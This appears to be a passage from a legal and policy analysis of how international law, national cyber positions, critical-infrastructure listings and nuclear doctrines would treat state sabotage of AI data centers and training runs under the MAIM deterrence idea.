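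The next category is forbidden intervention, which means coercing a state over matters it may decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Slovenia requires that the intruder intend to change the target state's behavior, and gives undermining critical services as an example. Criticism and sanctions do not count as intervention. MAIM fits this definition better than most hacking because its purpose is to make a government change its AI policy. A saboteur who only wanted to slow down a competing company would have a better defense against a charge of intervention.

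Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. The drafters left out economic pressure, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, confirmed in 1996 that the ban covers every kind of weapon. Government experts at the UN agreed in 2013 that the Charter applies to computer networks (Gronke and Steinbrecher, *International law*, 2026).

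Armed attack is the most serious category that sabotage can fall into. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Without Security Council authorization or the other state's consent, self-defense is the only generally accepted ground for using force abroad. A government that wants to answer sabotage with missiles must therefore show that it suffered an armed attack or that one was imminent.

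### Scale and effects

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that only the "most grave" uses of force are armed attacks, and that their "scale and effects" distinguish them from lesser uses, such as a mere frontier incident. The United States had armed and trained the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and the court held that this was a use of force. The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua had allegedly supplied other rebels. The court replied that supplying weapons to rebels might be unlawful force but was not an armed attack.

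The African Union's 55 member states explained the terms "scale" and "effects" in 2024. Scale includes how long an attack lasts, what and where its targets are, and which weapons the attacker uses, while effects are the damage it causes. Neither the International Court of Justice nor any government has set a numerical threshold for either.

*Oil Platforms* (Iran v. United States, 2003) shows how strictly the ICJ can apply the test. During the Iran–Iraq War, the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987, after a missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and again in 1988, after a mine badly damaged an American warship. The United States claimed self-defense, so the court required it to prove that Iran had attacked it. Searchers had found mines nearby with serial numbers matching Iranian stock, but the court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The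 traces hackers leave, such as reused code or a familiar server address, are easier to fake than a batch of mines, so a victim of sabotage could struggle to meet the same standard.

The court added that the incidents before the 1987 strike did not amount to an armed attack even when taken together, whoever was responsible. But it did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough. It found the 1988 response disproportionate because the navy had hit the platforms as part of a much larger operation, after a mine that killed nobody. Washington had also never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that destroying them wasn't necessary. Formally, the court was interpreting a 1955 treaty between the two countries, and several judges objected to how much it said about self-defense.

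The Tallinn Manual adapts these judgments to cyber operations. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber use of force. Rule 71 also uses scale and effects to determine whether an operation is an armed attack. Rule 72 requires a defensive response to be necessary and proportionate, and Rule 73 requires the attack to be under way or imminent. Rule 74 allows other states to help the state under attack.

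For doubtful cases, the experts listed factors that governments would probably consider, including how severe, immediate and direct the harm is, how far the intruder penetrated, whether the operation was military, and what it targeted. Only severity can be decisive on its own. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of official statements, found that no state had objected to this approach. Schmitt was the manual's general editor, so he was partly assessing the influence of his own work. The survey also found that governments choose different factors and add their own, so two governments could apply the same test to the same incident and disagree.

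### Where governments disagree

By early 2026, 27 of NATO's 32 members had published a view on the law of cyber operations, either individually or through the European Union, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. All 27 judge force by its effects, so they agree that a cyber operation counts as force if it does as much damage as a bomb. They disagree more about operations that cause no physical damage.

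In 2019, France's armed forces ministry said that a cyberattack could qualify as an armed attack if it killed many people or did "considerable physical or economic damage". Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had clearly accepted that economic harm alone could be enough. France's example was more cautious than its general statement, combining the paralysis of large parts of the country's activity with disasters and many victims.

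CCDCOE's *Self-defence* collects official positions, several of which fall between France's and a purely physical test. Singapore would count a long outage of its critical infrastructure as an armed attack "in certain limited circumstances". Ireland says an operation that only stops computer systems from working could be an armed attack, but expects any cyber operation to reach that level only in exceptional cases. The Netherlands notes that states have reached no consensus on whether attacks without deaths or physical damage qualify.

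Britain and Germany put more weight on physical harm. The British government lists destruction, injury and death as factors, and its 2018 examples were attacks on a nuclear reactor and an air traffic control system that killed many people. Germany uses similar factors and adds serious incursions into its territory. But it also calls the decision a political one, made within the limits of the law and taking account of the strategic situation. A German government that saw an AI project as vital to the country's security would therefore have some room to treat an attack on it as more serious than the physical damage alone would suggest.

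Unlike other states, the United States treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack that can justify force in self-defense. It has said, though, that a cyber operation would probably count as force if it caused death, injury or significant destruction. American policy therefore allows self-defense against small attacks but is fairly cautious about what kind of harm qualifies, while French policy leans toward requiring a larger attack but accepting more kinds of harm.

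Governments also have to decide whether to add small attacks together. The Tallinn experts would do so if the same attacker, or several acting together, carried out related attacks that were jointly grave enough to count as an armed attack. France, Singapore, NATO and Slovenia take much the same view. An opinion article in *The National* (2026), an Emirati newspaper, objects that no court has endorsed this and that it would give states a pretext for retaliation. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ considered several incidents together but found that they still did not amount to an armed attack, so it did not have to decide whether adding them up was right.

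AI sabotage might consist of many small faults over several years. If each fault is judged separately, a patient saboteur may never commit an armed attack. Judging them together closes that loophole, but the victim must then prove that one state was responsible for them all, and some may have been ordinary breakdowns.

China and Russia have said much less, and CCDCOE's collection on self-defense has no entry for either, though it has one for Iran. China accepts that the Charter's principles apply online but wants states to handle the law on resorting to force "with prudence", according to CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China* (2021). EU Cyber Direct reports that China considers it still unclear how self-defense applies to cyber operations. The chapter *The Chinese Approach to Jus ad Bellum in International Law and Cyberwarfare* (2024) concludes from Chinese conduct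 and UN votes that China defines "force" narrowly and reads the conditions for self-defense strictly. Russia wants a new binding treaty and has offered a draft, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*.

UN talks from 2021 to 2025 did not settle when a cyber operation becomes force. Negotiators removed a sentence on that question from the final report, according to The National. Australia, Japan and the European Union argued that existing law was enough, while Russia, China, Iran and Cuba wanted new binding rules, as Gronke and Steinbrecher describe. American and Chinese officials have very little basis for predicting how the other government would classify a ruined training run.

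### What the victim may do

A victim state can always use retorsion, such as blocking another country's access to its servers, because retorsion is lawful even if the other country broke no law. It can take countermeasures only if a state is responsible for an unlawful act against it. A state is responsible for its own agencies, and for outsiders who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Paying and equipping a group isn't enough by itself. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice did not hold the United States responsible for everything the Contras did.

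According to Slovenia's position paper, countermeasures must target the responsible state, be proportionate to the injury and be reversible as far as possible. Their purpose is to make that state obey the law again, and they may not involve force. The victim state should normally give notice of its plans and demand that the responsible state stop, although it may skip the warning in an emergency. One possible countermeasure is to disrupt the server that an intruder is using. If the victim has accused the wrong state, its countermeasure is unlawful.

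A victim that cannot identify a responsible state may still be able to plead necessity. This plea excuses an otherwise unlawful act if nothing else would protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Slovenia mentions protecting an electricity grid as an example of when the plea might apply.

In self-defense, necessity means that nothing short of force would stop the attack. The United States says that a victim state should first consider whether better network defenses would be enough. Proportionality limits force to what is needed to end the attack, so the response need not match the damage. It need not use the same means either, so a state can lawfully answer a cyberattack with a missile. The victim state must report its action to the Security Council.

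### One data center, four attacks

Whether sabotage of a data center counts as an armed attack depends on how the term is read. Suppose a rival state's intelligence service sabotages a data center where a company is training an AI model in its own country, and everyone knows who is responsible. On a strict reading, the sabotage is an armed attack only if it causes deaths, injuries or physical destruction comparable to a serious conventional attack. A broad reading also counts lost services and economic harm. No government follows either reading exactly.

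| What happens | Strict reading | Broad reading | Strongest lawful response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spies copy the model's weights | Espionage, no breach | Violation of sovereignty | Strict: protest and retorsion. Broad: countermeasures |
| Hackers ruin a training run but damage no equipment | Violation of sovereignty, perhaps intervention | Perhaps a use of force | Countermeasures on either reading |
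| A cyberattack wrecks the transformers | Use of force | Armed attack | Strict: countermeasures. Broad: force |
| A missile kills staff | Armed attack | Armed attack | Force on either reading |

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If someone steals them, the company still has its own copy and nothing stops working. The weights may be worth billions of dollars, but The National's article argues that financial loss, however large, is not force. On a broad reading of sovereignty, the break-in itself is a violation. Even then, countermeasures would do little, since nobody can verify that a thief has deleted every copy. France says that penetrating its military systems to weaken its defenses could be a use of force, so stealing a model from a defense ministry's network might be more serious than stealing the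 same model from a company.

In the second case, hackers corrupt the calculations and ruin ten weeks of work. The chips still run, so a strict lawyer could argue that the hackers only changed data. Under Slovenia's test, the attack would violate sovereignty if the system stopped working properly, even temporarily. If the rival wanted to force a change in AI policy, the attack was probably also an unlawful intervention. France could go further and call it a use of force, because it considers the attacker's identity and intent and the depth of the intrusion.

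Sabotaging a training run would be much harder to classify as an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam quote a test by the legal scholars Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó for operations that do no immediate physical harm. The operation must prevent the state from performing essential functions for a long time, or be clearly intended to, and it must be hard to reverse. Sabotage of most training runs would fail this test because no public service depends on an unfinished model and the company has saved earlier copies. Sabotage of a model that already ran a country's hospitals or air defenses might meet it. A government that believes it is in a decisive race will care most about the lost time, but none of the positions in CCDCOE's collection mentions lost time as a kind of damage.

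Wrecked transformers are physical damage, so most governments would probably call the third case a use of force. Slovenia also treats the deliberate targeting of critical infrastructure as a sign that an operation was a use of force. Denmark says interfering with a power station's operating system could be an armed attack if it caused serious physical damage. On a strict reading, a few ruined machines and no injuries would still be closer to a frontier incident than to an armed attack. A broad reading would also count the homes without power, the wait of two years or more for replacements, and any deaths in the blackout. Australia and New Zealand consider indirect consequences that the attacker could reasonably have expected. The American government would not need to decide whether the damage was grave enough, because it does not require an armed attack to be graver than other unlawful uses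 of force.

Even then, the right of self-defense might allow very little. If the attack is over and the company has removed the hackers, bombing the rival looks like punishment, which self-defense does not cover. If the hackers can still reach other substations, the victim should first try to disconnect them. If that fails, it could disable the computers the attack is coming from. Destroying a similar facility, such as the rival's data center, may signal restraint, but the legal question is whether it would help stop the attack, and usually it wouldn't.

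The missile strike is an armed attack on either reading, provided that the rival meant to hit the country. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ doubted that Iran had aimed at the American-flagged tanker, because the missile was supposedly fired from too far away to target one ship. A stray missile would raise the same doubt. If the strike was deliberate and more are likely, the victim may attack the launchers and whatever else it must hit to prevent further strikes. The laws of war then determine which targets it may choose.

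### Data centers on foreign soil

Many large data centers belong to foreign companies. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that Iran's bombardment began an armed conflict with both host countries, but leaves aside whether Iran had any right to use force.

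The right of self-defense belongs to the state whose territory the attacker hits, here the Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon's nationality doesn't turn the strikes into an attack on the United States. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States based its self-defense claim partly on damage to a tanker that sailed under another country's flag. The ICJ held that this was not in itself an attack on the United States, regardless of who owned the ship. For a data center, the equivalent of the flag is its location, which is even clearer than a ship's nationality.

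The United States could still join in through collective self-defense. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua* that the state under attack must first declare itself a victim and ask for help. A host government that wants to avoid a war can therefore deny the company's home state its best legal ground for using force. The requirement made no practical difference in March 2026 because the United States was already at war with Iran.

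An attack on a country's armed forces abroad can be an attack on that country. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression mentions armed forces but not companies' property. It doesn't address a military AI system that runs on rented servers in a commercial building. If American employees died, the US government might claim a right to protect its citizens abroad, as some governments have done. Other governments dispute that right, and it would justify rescuing people in danger more easily than retaliating for an attack on a building.

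When a data center goes down, customers in other countries may lose banking or payment services. Finland says a cyberattack must have serious effects in the target state's territory, or in areas under its jurisdiction, to be comparable to a use of force. A country that depended on a foreign data center might meet that condition, but it would still have trouble showing that it was the target.

A company whose data center is attacked has almost no claim against the attacker. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, cites a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that the US Navy cut during its war with Spain in 1898. The cables belonged to a British company, which also had to carry Spanish government messages. The tribunal held that the United States owed no compensation for a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel expects cloud companies that serve both civilians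 and governments to be denied compensation too.

### Sabotaging an AI project in self-defense

Hendrycks and Khoja describe a world in which states would sabotage AI projects that they saw as "imminent threats to their survival". MIRI's essay on MAIM cites a more drastic proposal, under which countries that had agreed to restrict AI would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country outside the agreement. In both cases, states would act before the danger arrives. Most governments that have addressed the question accept that a state may use force in self-defense before it is attacked, but only if an armed attack is imminent.

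The traditional standard for self-defense comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States to destroy a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would be hard to justify attacking a months-long training run under this standard, because other states would have time to deliberate.

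Australia and most of the Tallinn experts prefer a looser standard, which Schmitt and Pakkam call the "last window of opportunity". Under it, a state may act if its opponent is clearly committed to launching an armed attack and the state would lose its last chance to defend itself by waiting. Supporters of MAIM have a serious argument that waiting could lose that chance, because a state with superintelligence might be impossible to stop. Their case that the opponent is committed to an attack is much weaker. A government that trains a powerful model is acquiring a capability, as governments do whenever they develop weapons, and doing so does not commit it to attacking anyone.

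France and Brazil reject preventive self-defense against dangers of this kind. Germany considers it unlawful to strike a prospective attacker before an attack has begun. The African Union's members question whether states may ever act in anticipation of an attack. The Security Council also unanimously condemned the nearest precedent, Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

A state could justify sabotage more easily if it had good evidence that its rival planned a particular attack, such as disabling the state's nuclear forces as soon as the rival's AI model was ready. Satellite images and chip counts reveal little about a government's intentions, so the state would need spies or intercepted messages to get that evidence. It would still have to show that talks or inspections could not remove the danger, and then choose the least destructive method that would work. Spoiling the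 training run might be lawful in a case where an airstrike would not be.

A state may instead fear that a rival will accidentally lose control of its AI. Self-defense is a poor justification for sabotage in that case because nobody is planning an attack. The plea of necessity fits somewhat better, but it cannot excuse the use of force, so it could at most cover sabotage that falls short of force. It is also unavailable to a state that helped create the peril. The United States or China would have trouble meeting that condition, since each could say that the other's racing to develop AI had contributed to the danger.

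If none of these arguments works, a state whose sabotage does grave physical damage has committed an armed attack. The state with the dangerous AI project would then have the right of self-defense, even if the attacker sincerely believed it was acting to survive.

Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as its use, so a threat of sabotage can be unlawful even if no one carries it out. Finland says that a threatened cyberattack could break this rule if the threat is precise enough and directed at another state. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments announce their plans for escalation. If a plan included bombing a rival's data center once training passed a certain size, announcing it would be unlawful unless the bombing itself would be lawful. Threatening to spoil a training run without damaging anything might not count as a threat of force. The most violent steps on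 the MAIM escalation ladder are therefore the hardest to announce lawfully, although they are the ones a rival would most need to understand.

A treaty limiting AI training would slightly strengthen a saboteur's legal position. A member that exceeded the limit would break international law, and the others could respond with countermeasures, such as suspending trade commitments to cut off its supply of chips. They could not bomb it without another legal basis. The Security Council could authorize force against a project it considered a threat to peace, but the United States and China can each veto that. A country that had never joined the treaty would not breach it by building a data center, so the members would have even less legal basis for the airstrike that MIRI's essay mentions.

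## Listing data centers as critical infrastructure

A government cannot change the law on armed attack alone, but it can decide which facilities on its territory count as critical infrastructure. Britain and the European Union have put data centers in this category, and campaigners in the United States want a category for AI as a whole. Listing is a domestic measure, meant mostly to make operators more careful and to speed up government help. Whether it also changes the response a foreign attacker can expect is a separate question.

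### What a listing changes

A listing mainly affects the obligations between a government and the companies on its territory. Operators may have to assess their risks, meet security standards, vet their staff and report serious incidents. In return they get help, which for American companies can include emergency response teams, security software and intelligence about threats as they appear, often free of charge (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

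Some laws also punish attacks on critical infrastructure more severely. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to set a maximum sentence of at least five years for serious interference with the computer systems of critical infrastructure. Such penalties may worry local saboteurs, but an intelligence officer working from abroad has little to fear from them. Severe penalties also do not always depend on a listing. Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, sabotage for a foreign power can bring a life sentence whatever the target.

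### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The government promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats and priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, but imposed no new legal duties at the time. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed such duties. As introduced, the bill covers data centers with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. A one-gigawatt AI campus would have 100 times the capacity of the higher threshold. The bill requires operators to give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

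The European Union did this through two directives adopted in 2022. NIS2, its main cybersecurity law, lists data center service providers under "sectors of high criticality". The reporting deadlines are the same as in the British bill, with a final report due after a month, and the largest operators face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. But the preamble to NIS2 excludes data centers that a company owns and runs for itself. An AI developer that trains models in its own building might therefore fall outside this category, although it could still be covered as, for example, a cloud provider.

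The companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, deals with sabotage, natural disasters and other physical dangers. It requires member states to identify their critical entities by July 17, 2026, and its list of sectors includes data center providers. But it exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties because NIS2 already applies. NIS2 requires operators to protect the physical surroundings of their systems, but neither directive sets out how a government should respond if a foreign state attacks a data center.

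China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure protect important networks and information systems, not types of building. They name fields such as energy, finance, transport and the defense industry, and also cover other systems whose failure could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public interest. The regulator for each field decides which systems qualify and informs the operators. China doesn't publish a list of these systems, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular AI data center is included.

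China places fairly heavy duties on operators, who must check the backgrounds of key security staff, test their systems at least once a year and report major incidents. Nobody may probe a protected system for weaknesses without permission. Energy and telecommunications companies must give priority to keeping other critical systems running, which matters for a data center that depends on the public grid. Chinese cybersecurity law also lets the authorities freeze the assets of foreigners who seriously damage critical systems, which is the closest any of these texts comes to specifying a response to a foreign attacker.

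*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, reports that the Iranian strikes of March 2026 strengthened calls in the Gulf to list data centers as critical infrastructure. No Gulf government appears to have published a new listing in response. Saudi Arabia has had cybersecurity rules for what it calls critical systems since 2019, but such rules offer little protection against drones. RUSI also asks whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centers, and what the owners would owe in return.

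### The American position

The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and in late 2026 neither data centers nor AI had its own sector. A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. President Biden kept the 16 sectors in a 2024 directive, NSM-22, which assigns each a lead agency.

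In March 2026 President Trump's Cyber Strategy named data centers as critical infrastructure, alongside the energy grid and hospitals (quoted in Mondaq's *New National Cyber Strategy and EO Lays Out a Path*). The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes them as part of the information technology sector, but the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) finds that AI data centers fall under several sectors and answer to different agencies. It notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to them, and it proposes making them a 17th critical infrastructure sector.

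Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector also brings fewer benefits than it once did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Trump administration ended the legal framework for confidential talks between government and operators in March 2025. That month the White House also ordered a review of critical infrastructure policy, to be finished within 180 days. The Department of Homeland Security did not propose a replacement for the framework until July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). In October the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the sectors, published a strategic plan that mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

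Other instruments partly overlap with a critical infrastructure listing. In a June memo, President Trump directed national security agencies to guard the most advanced models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists federal reviews of foreign investment, limits on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls on chips. Those rules mainly govern who can buy, see or use what is inside a data center, and do much less to keep it running after an attack.

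*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the fullest case for a new sector. It applies four tests that CISA proposed for new sectors. The facilities must share a common function, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate, and the coordination that comes with a listing must help. The proposed sector would include AI developers, data centers, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. A lead agency would set security standards, companies would have to report cyber incidents, and intelligence agencies would assess the threats and share what they could.

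Space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology) were also candidates, but neither became a sector in 2024. ARI argues that AI qualifies where they did not, because no agency has authority equal to its risks and because dangers such as stolen model weights have no parallel elsewhere. The second reason is a fair answer to the officials' objection that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. The space precedent is harder to answer. By ARI's own account, officials rejected a space sector because space was already part of so many others, and much of ARI's argument is that AI is now part of nearly everything.

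Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expects the most advanced models to be covered one day, through either a new sector or existing ones. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead. In September the administration was debating whether to declare AI critical infrastructure, and industry groups were still lobbying for it on November 20, when Boguslaw (2026) described their campaign in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*. Boguslaw's sources feared that a listing would mainly increase surveillance of people who criticize AI companies, by making it easier for the companies and federal police to exchange information about those people.

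The White House press release *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (November 26, 2026) announces a coordinated effort that includes modernizing federal systems. The release does not itself create a critical infrastructure sector, which presidents have done through formal directives such as NSM-22.

In August 2026 the White House dropped data centers and high-performance data storage from its list of critical and emerging technologies, according to TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage*. That list guides research funding, cooperation with allies and export policy. It does not determine the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so the removal did not change data centers' status as critical infrastructure. The revised document still mentions data storage and security under another heading.

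### Power plants and chip factories

Power supply is more firmly established in these systems than data centers are. Every list compared here includes energy, and the United States has a separate sector for nuclear reactors and materials. An attack on the substation outside an AI campus may therefore hit infrastructure that was listed decades before the campus existed. The United States also covers American transformer manufacturers under its critical manufacturing sector.

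Chip factories are less consistently included. NIS2 puts makers of electronic products in its second tier, "other critical sectors", where the maximum fines are lower. Taiwan counts the science parks that house many of its chip factories as critical infrastructure.

| | Data centers | Power supply | Chip factories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Listed since 2024 | Listed | No sector of their own |
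| European Union | Listed, except those a company runs for itself | Listed | Second tier of NIS2 |
| China | Case by case, unpublished | Energy systems named | Case by case, unpublished |
| United States | Within information technology | Listed | No sector of their own; closest to information technology |

Britain and the United States do not list chip factories separately as critical infrastructure, even though destroying one could set back AI development for longer than destroying a data center.

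### The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure

National lists have some meaning abroad because of a norm that government experts agreed at the United Nations in 2015. Under the norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs the services it provides to the public. The experts came from 20 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. The General Assembly then called on all member states to follow the experts' report, and all of them reaffirmed its norms in 2021.

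The norm is not binding, because the experts called their norms voluntary and the General Assembly's endorsement did not turn them into a treaty. It also adds little to existing law, since it refers only to activity that already violates a state's obligations. A government that denies having broken international law can deny having broken the norm for the same reason. The norm also concerns only peacetime cyber operations, so it would not cover a drone strike.

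UN experts have accepted that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. A British or European listing therefore makes it easier to argue that the norm protecting critical infrastructure covers a data center. The American government can make the same argument because it lists information technology as a critical sector. China would have to reveal that a particular system was on its unpublished list, or assert after the attack that the system was critical.

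Some sabotage of AI would still fall outside the norm. Hackers who corrupted a training run without harming equipment might not have damaged infrastructure in the ordinary sense, and they would not have stopped any public service. Hackers who had only gained access for later use would not yet have done either. The norm fits an attack on a power transformer or a busy cloud data center much better than it fits the quiet interference with research on the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder.

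### Listing does not make an attack an armed attack

Whether an attack on a data center is legally an "armed attack" depends on its scale and effects, not on whether the data center is listed as critical infrastructure. The UN Charter doesn't mention critical infrastructure. If listing were enough, any government could widen its own right to use force by adding entries to a domestic register, without the consent of the states it might then attack. A missile that kills a data center's staff can be an armed attack even if the site is unlisted, and listing a site almost certainly doesn't make a brief outage there an armed attack.

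A listing can still be useful evidence, because some governments, including Slovenia and Singapore, give weight to whether the target was critical infrastructure. In a borderline case, a government that had listed a data center years earlier could show that it didn't invent the site's importance after the attack. The attacker would also find it harder to claim that wider harm was unforeseeable, but the government would still have to prove the harm.

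Listing data centers as critical infrastructure helps least with those that American companies have built abroad. The American Security Project observes that no legal framework defines the US government's obligations toward privately owned, US-linked AI infrastructure in other countries. A US critical infrastructure sector for AI could include a company's headquarters and its data centers in Virginia, but it would not make a strike on the same company's building in Dubai an attack on the United States.

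### Whether listing deters

ARI suggests that attackers look for targets whose loss would have large consequences, that are easy to attack, and that carry a low risk of escalation. Listing could affect all three. The security duties that come with it make a site harder to attack, and the label may raise the risk of escalation, because a government that has called a site vital will find it embarrassing not to respond to an attack. But the label also confirms that losing the site would have large consequences, which could make it a more attractive target.

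These effects can cancel out, as the MAIM example illustrates with invented figures. Covert sabotage with a 30% chance of success was worthwhile if the attacker put the chance of being treated as an armed attacker below 6%. If a listing raises the target's value to the attacker from 100 to 150, that threshold rises to 9% and sabotage becomes more tempting. If better security then cuts the chance of success to 20%, the threshold falls back to 6%. The listing then has no net deterrent effect unless it also makes the attacker expect a stronger reaction.

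The worry that listing sites marks them as targets has a historical basis. The Congressional Research Service traces the idea of critical infrastructure partly to American and British planners who were looking for the best things to bomb. In the Second World War they struggled to find the plants whose loss would cripple the German and Japanese war economies, and the damage often mattered less than they expected because the rest of the system adapted. An accurate German or Japanese list of critical plants would have helped them greatly.

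For AI data centers, though, a list of addresses would reveal little, because anyone can find the largest sites in satellite images and building permits. An attacker usually can't see which hospitals, banks or military units depend on which building. RUSI points out that cloud companies do not publish their customers' names or where they keep each customer's work, and that most governments don't know this either. Collecting this information is one of the best reasons for listing data centers, since a government needs it to decide what to protect first. But a record of who depends on each site would also be far more valuable to steal than a list of addresses.

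The United States publishes its critical infrastructure sectors, but its list of the most important organizations will not be public, according to the law firm Freshfields. NSM-22 called for this list of "systemically important entities," organizations whose failure would do exceptional harm. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* explains that officials will use it to decide who gets help first. Keeping the list secret avoids pointing out targets, but it also means the list cannot deter an adversary from attacking a particular site. Any deterrence has to come from the published sectors, which are very broad.

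Broad categories make poor red lines. The Department of Homeland Security's database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress then required a shorter, classified list. By May 2021 that list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top tier, but CISA officials and others still told government auditors that it was of little use. The database was meant to help domestic planners, not to warn enemies. But a threat to defend 77,069 places equally would not have been believable, and a rival is unlikely to guess correctly which assets are critical when officials cannot agree among themselves.

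The United States has tried using its list of critical infrastructure sectors to warn against attacks. At their Geneva summit in June 2021, President Biden gave President Putin a list of the 16 sectors and said they should be off limits to attack, by cyber or other means. The list arguably covered data centers already, since information technology is one of the sectors. But it also covered so much of the economy, from dams to commercial buildings, that Putin could reasonably have doubted whether the United States would respond to every attack.

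Three months later, BlackMatter, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that had promised to spare critical infrastructure, attacked an Iowa grain cooperative and demanded $5.9 million. The cooperative protested that it was critical infrastructure, and food and agriculture is one of the 16 sectors, but the gang disagreed. We can infer little about Putin's reaction from this case, because the attackers were criminals, not a government. But it shows that an attacker can know about the category and still read it more narrowly than the victim does.

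States have also broken into listed networks despite the label. The American Security Project cites CISA's finding that Chinese hackers had kept access to US communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, and all four sectors were on the list throughout. The hackers had not yet used that access to attack, perhaps because China feared retaliation. If so, that fear probably came from the obvious harm of a national blackout, which China would expect Washington to answer with or without a list.

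The better argument for listing data centers is that it could make sabotage less effective. Staff checks, spare equipment and quick reporting reduce what an attacker gains, even if the attacker doesn't know about the listing. Reporting would also help the victim classify an incident, because investigators could compare a failed transformer at one site with similar failures elsewhere instead of treating it as an isolated accident. To deter attackers through fear of retaliation, a government would have to be more specific about how it would respond. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to finish a study by December 2026 on how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and the infrastructure that supports them.

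## Whether nuclear doctrines cover an attack on AI infrastructure

The most severe threat a government could make to protect its AI infrastructure is nuclear retaliation. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all published policies on when they would use nuclear weapons, and none of these policies names data centers, chip factories or AI as a reason. But all except China's use phrases broad enough to cover a very destructive attack on such targets. The vagueness is partly deliberate, for the reasons Schelling gave for leaving red lines unclear. The policies are much better evidence of the options a government has kept open than of how it would respond.

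### The United States

An American administration usually sets out its nuclear policy in a Nuclear Posture Review. The 2018 review, from President Trump's first term, reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", to defend the vital interests of the United States, its allies and partners. These circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of any of those countries. Attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that detect an incoming strike also count.

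Data centers, power grids and chip factories are infrastructure, so an attack on any of them could meet the wording of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review if it was grave enough. The word "partners" arguably covers Taiwan's chip factories, although the United States has no defense treaty with Taiwan. The review also does not limit the means of attack. When a draft leaked in January 2018, critics took it as a threat to answer hacking with nuclear weapons, and Pentagon officials denied that they had lowered the threshold. Nobody defined "significant" or "strategic". Ten weeks of lost AI training at one company would be hard to describe that way, but a winter blackout across several states might qualify.

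President Biden's 2022 review dropped the phrase about non-nuclear strategic attacks, along with the examples. It kept "extreme circumstances" and "vital interests", and it called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons, which implies that they have others. Biden had earlier favored making deterring such attacks their sole purpose. The review rejected both that idea and a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage". It did set a "very high bar" for nuclear use. Under the 2022 review, an attack on the grid could still qualify as grounds for a nuclear response, but officials would have to argue from its effects instead of citing the word "infrastructure".

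Later American documents changed little on this point. A November 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy focused on deterring Russia, China and North Korea at the same time, and did not bring back the 2018 examples. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 promises to modernize the arsenal but sets no new conditions for using it.

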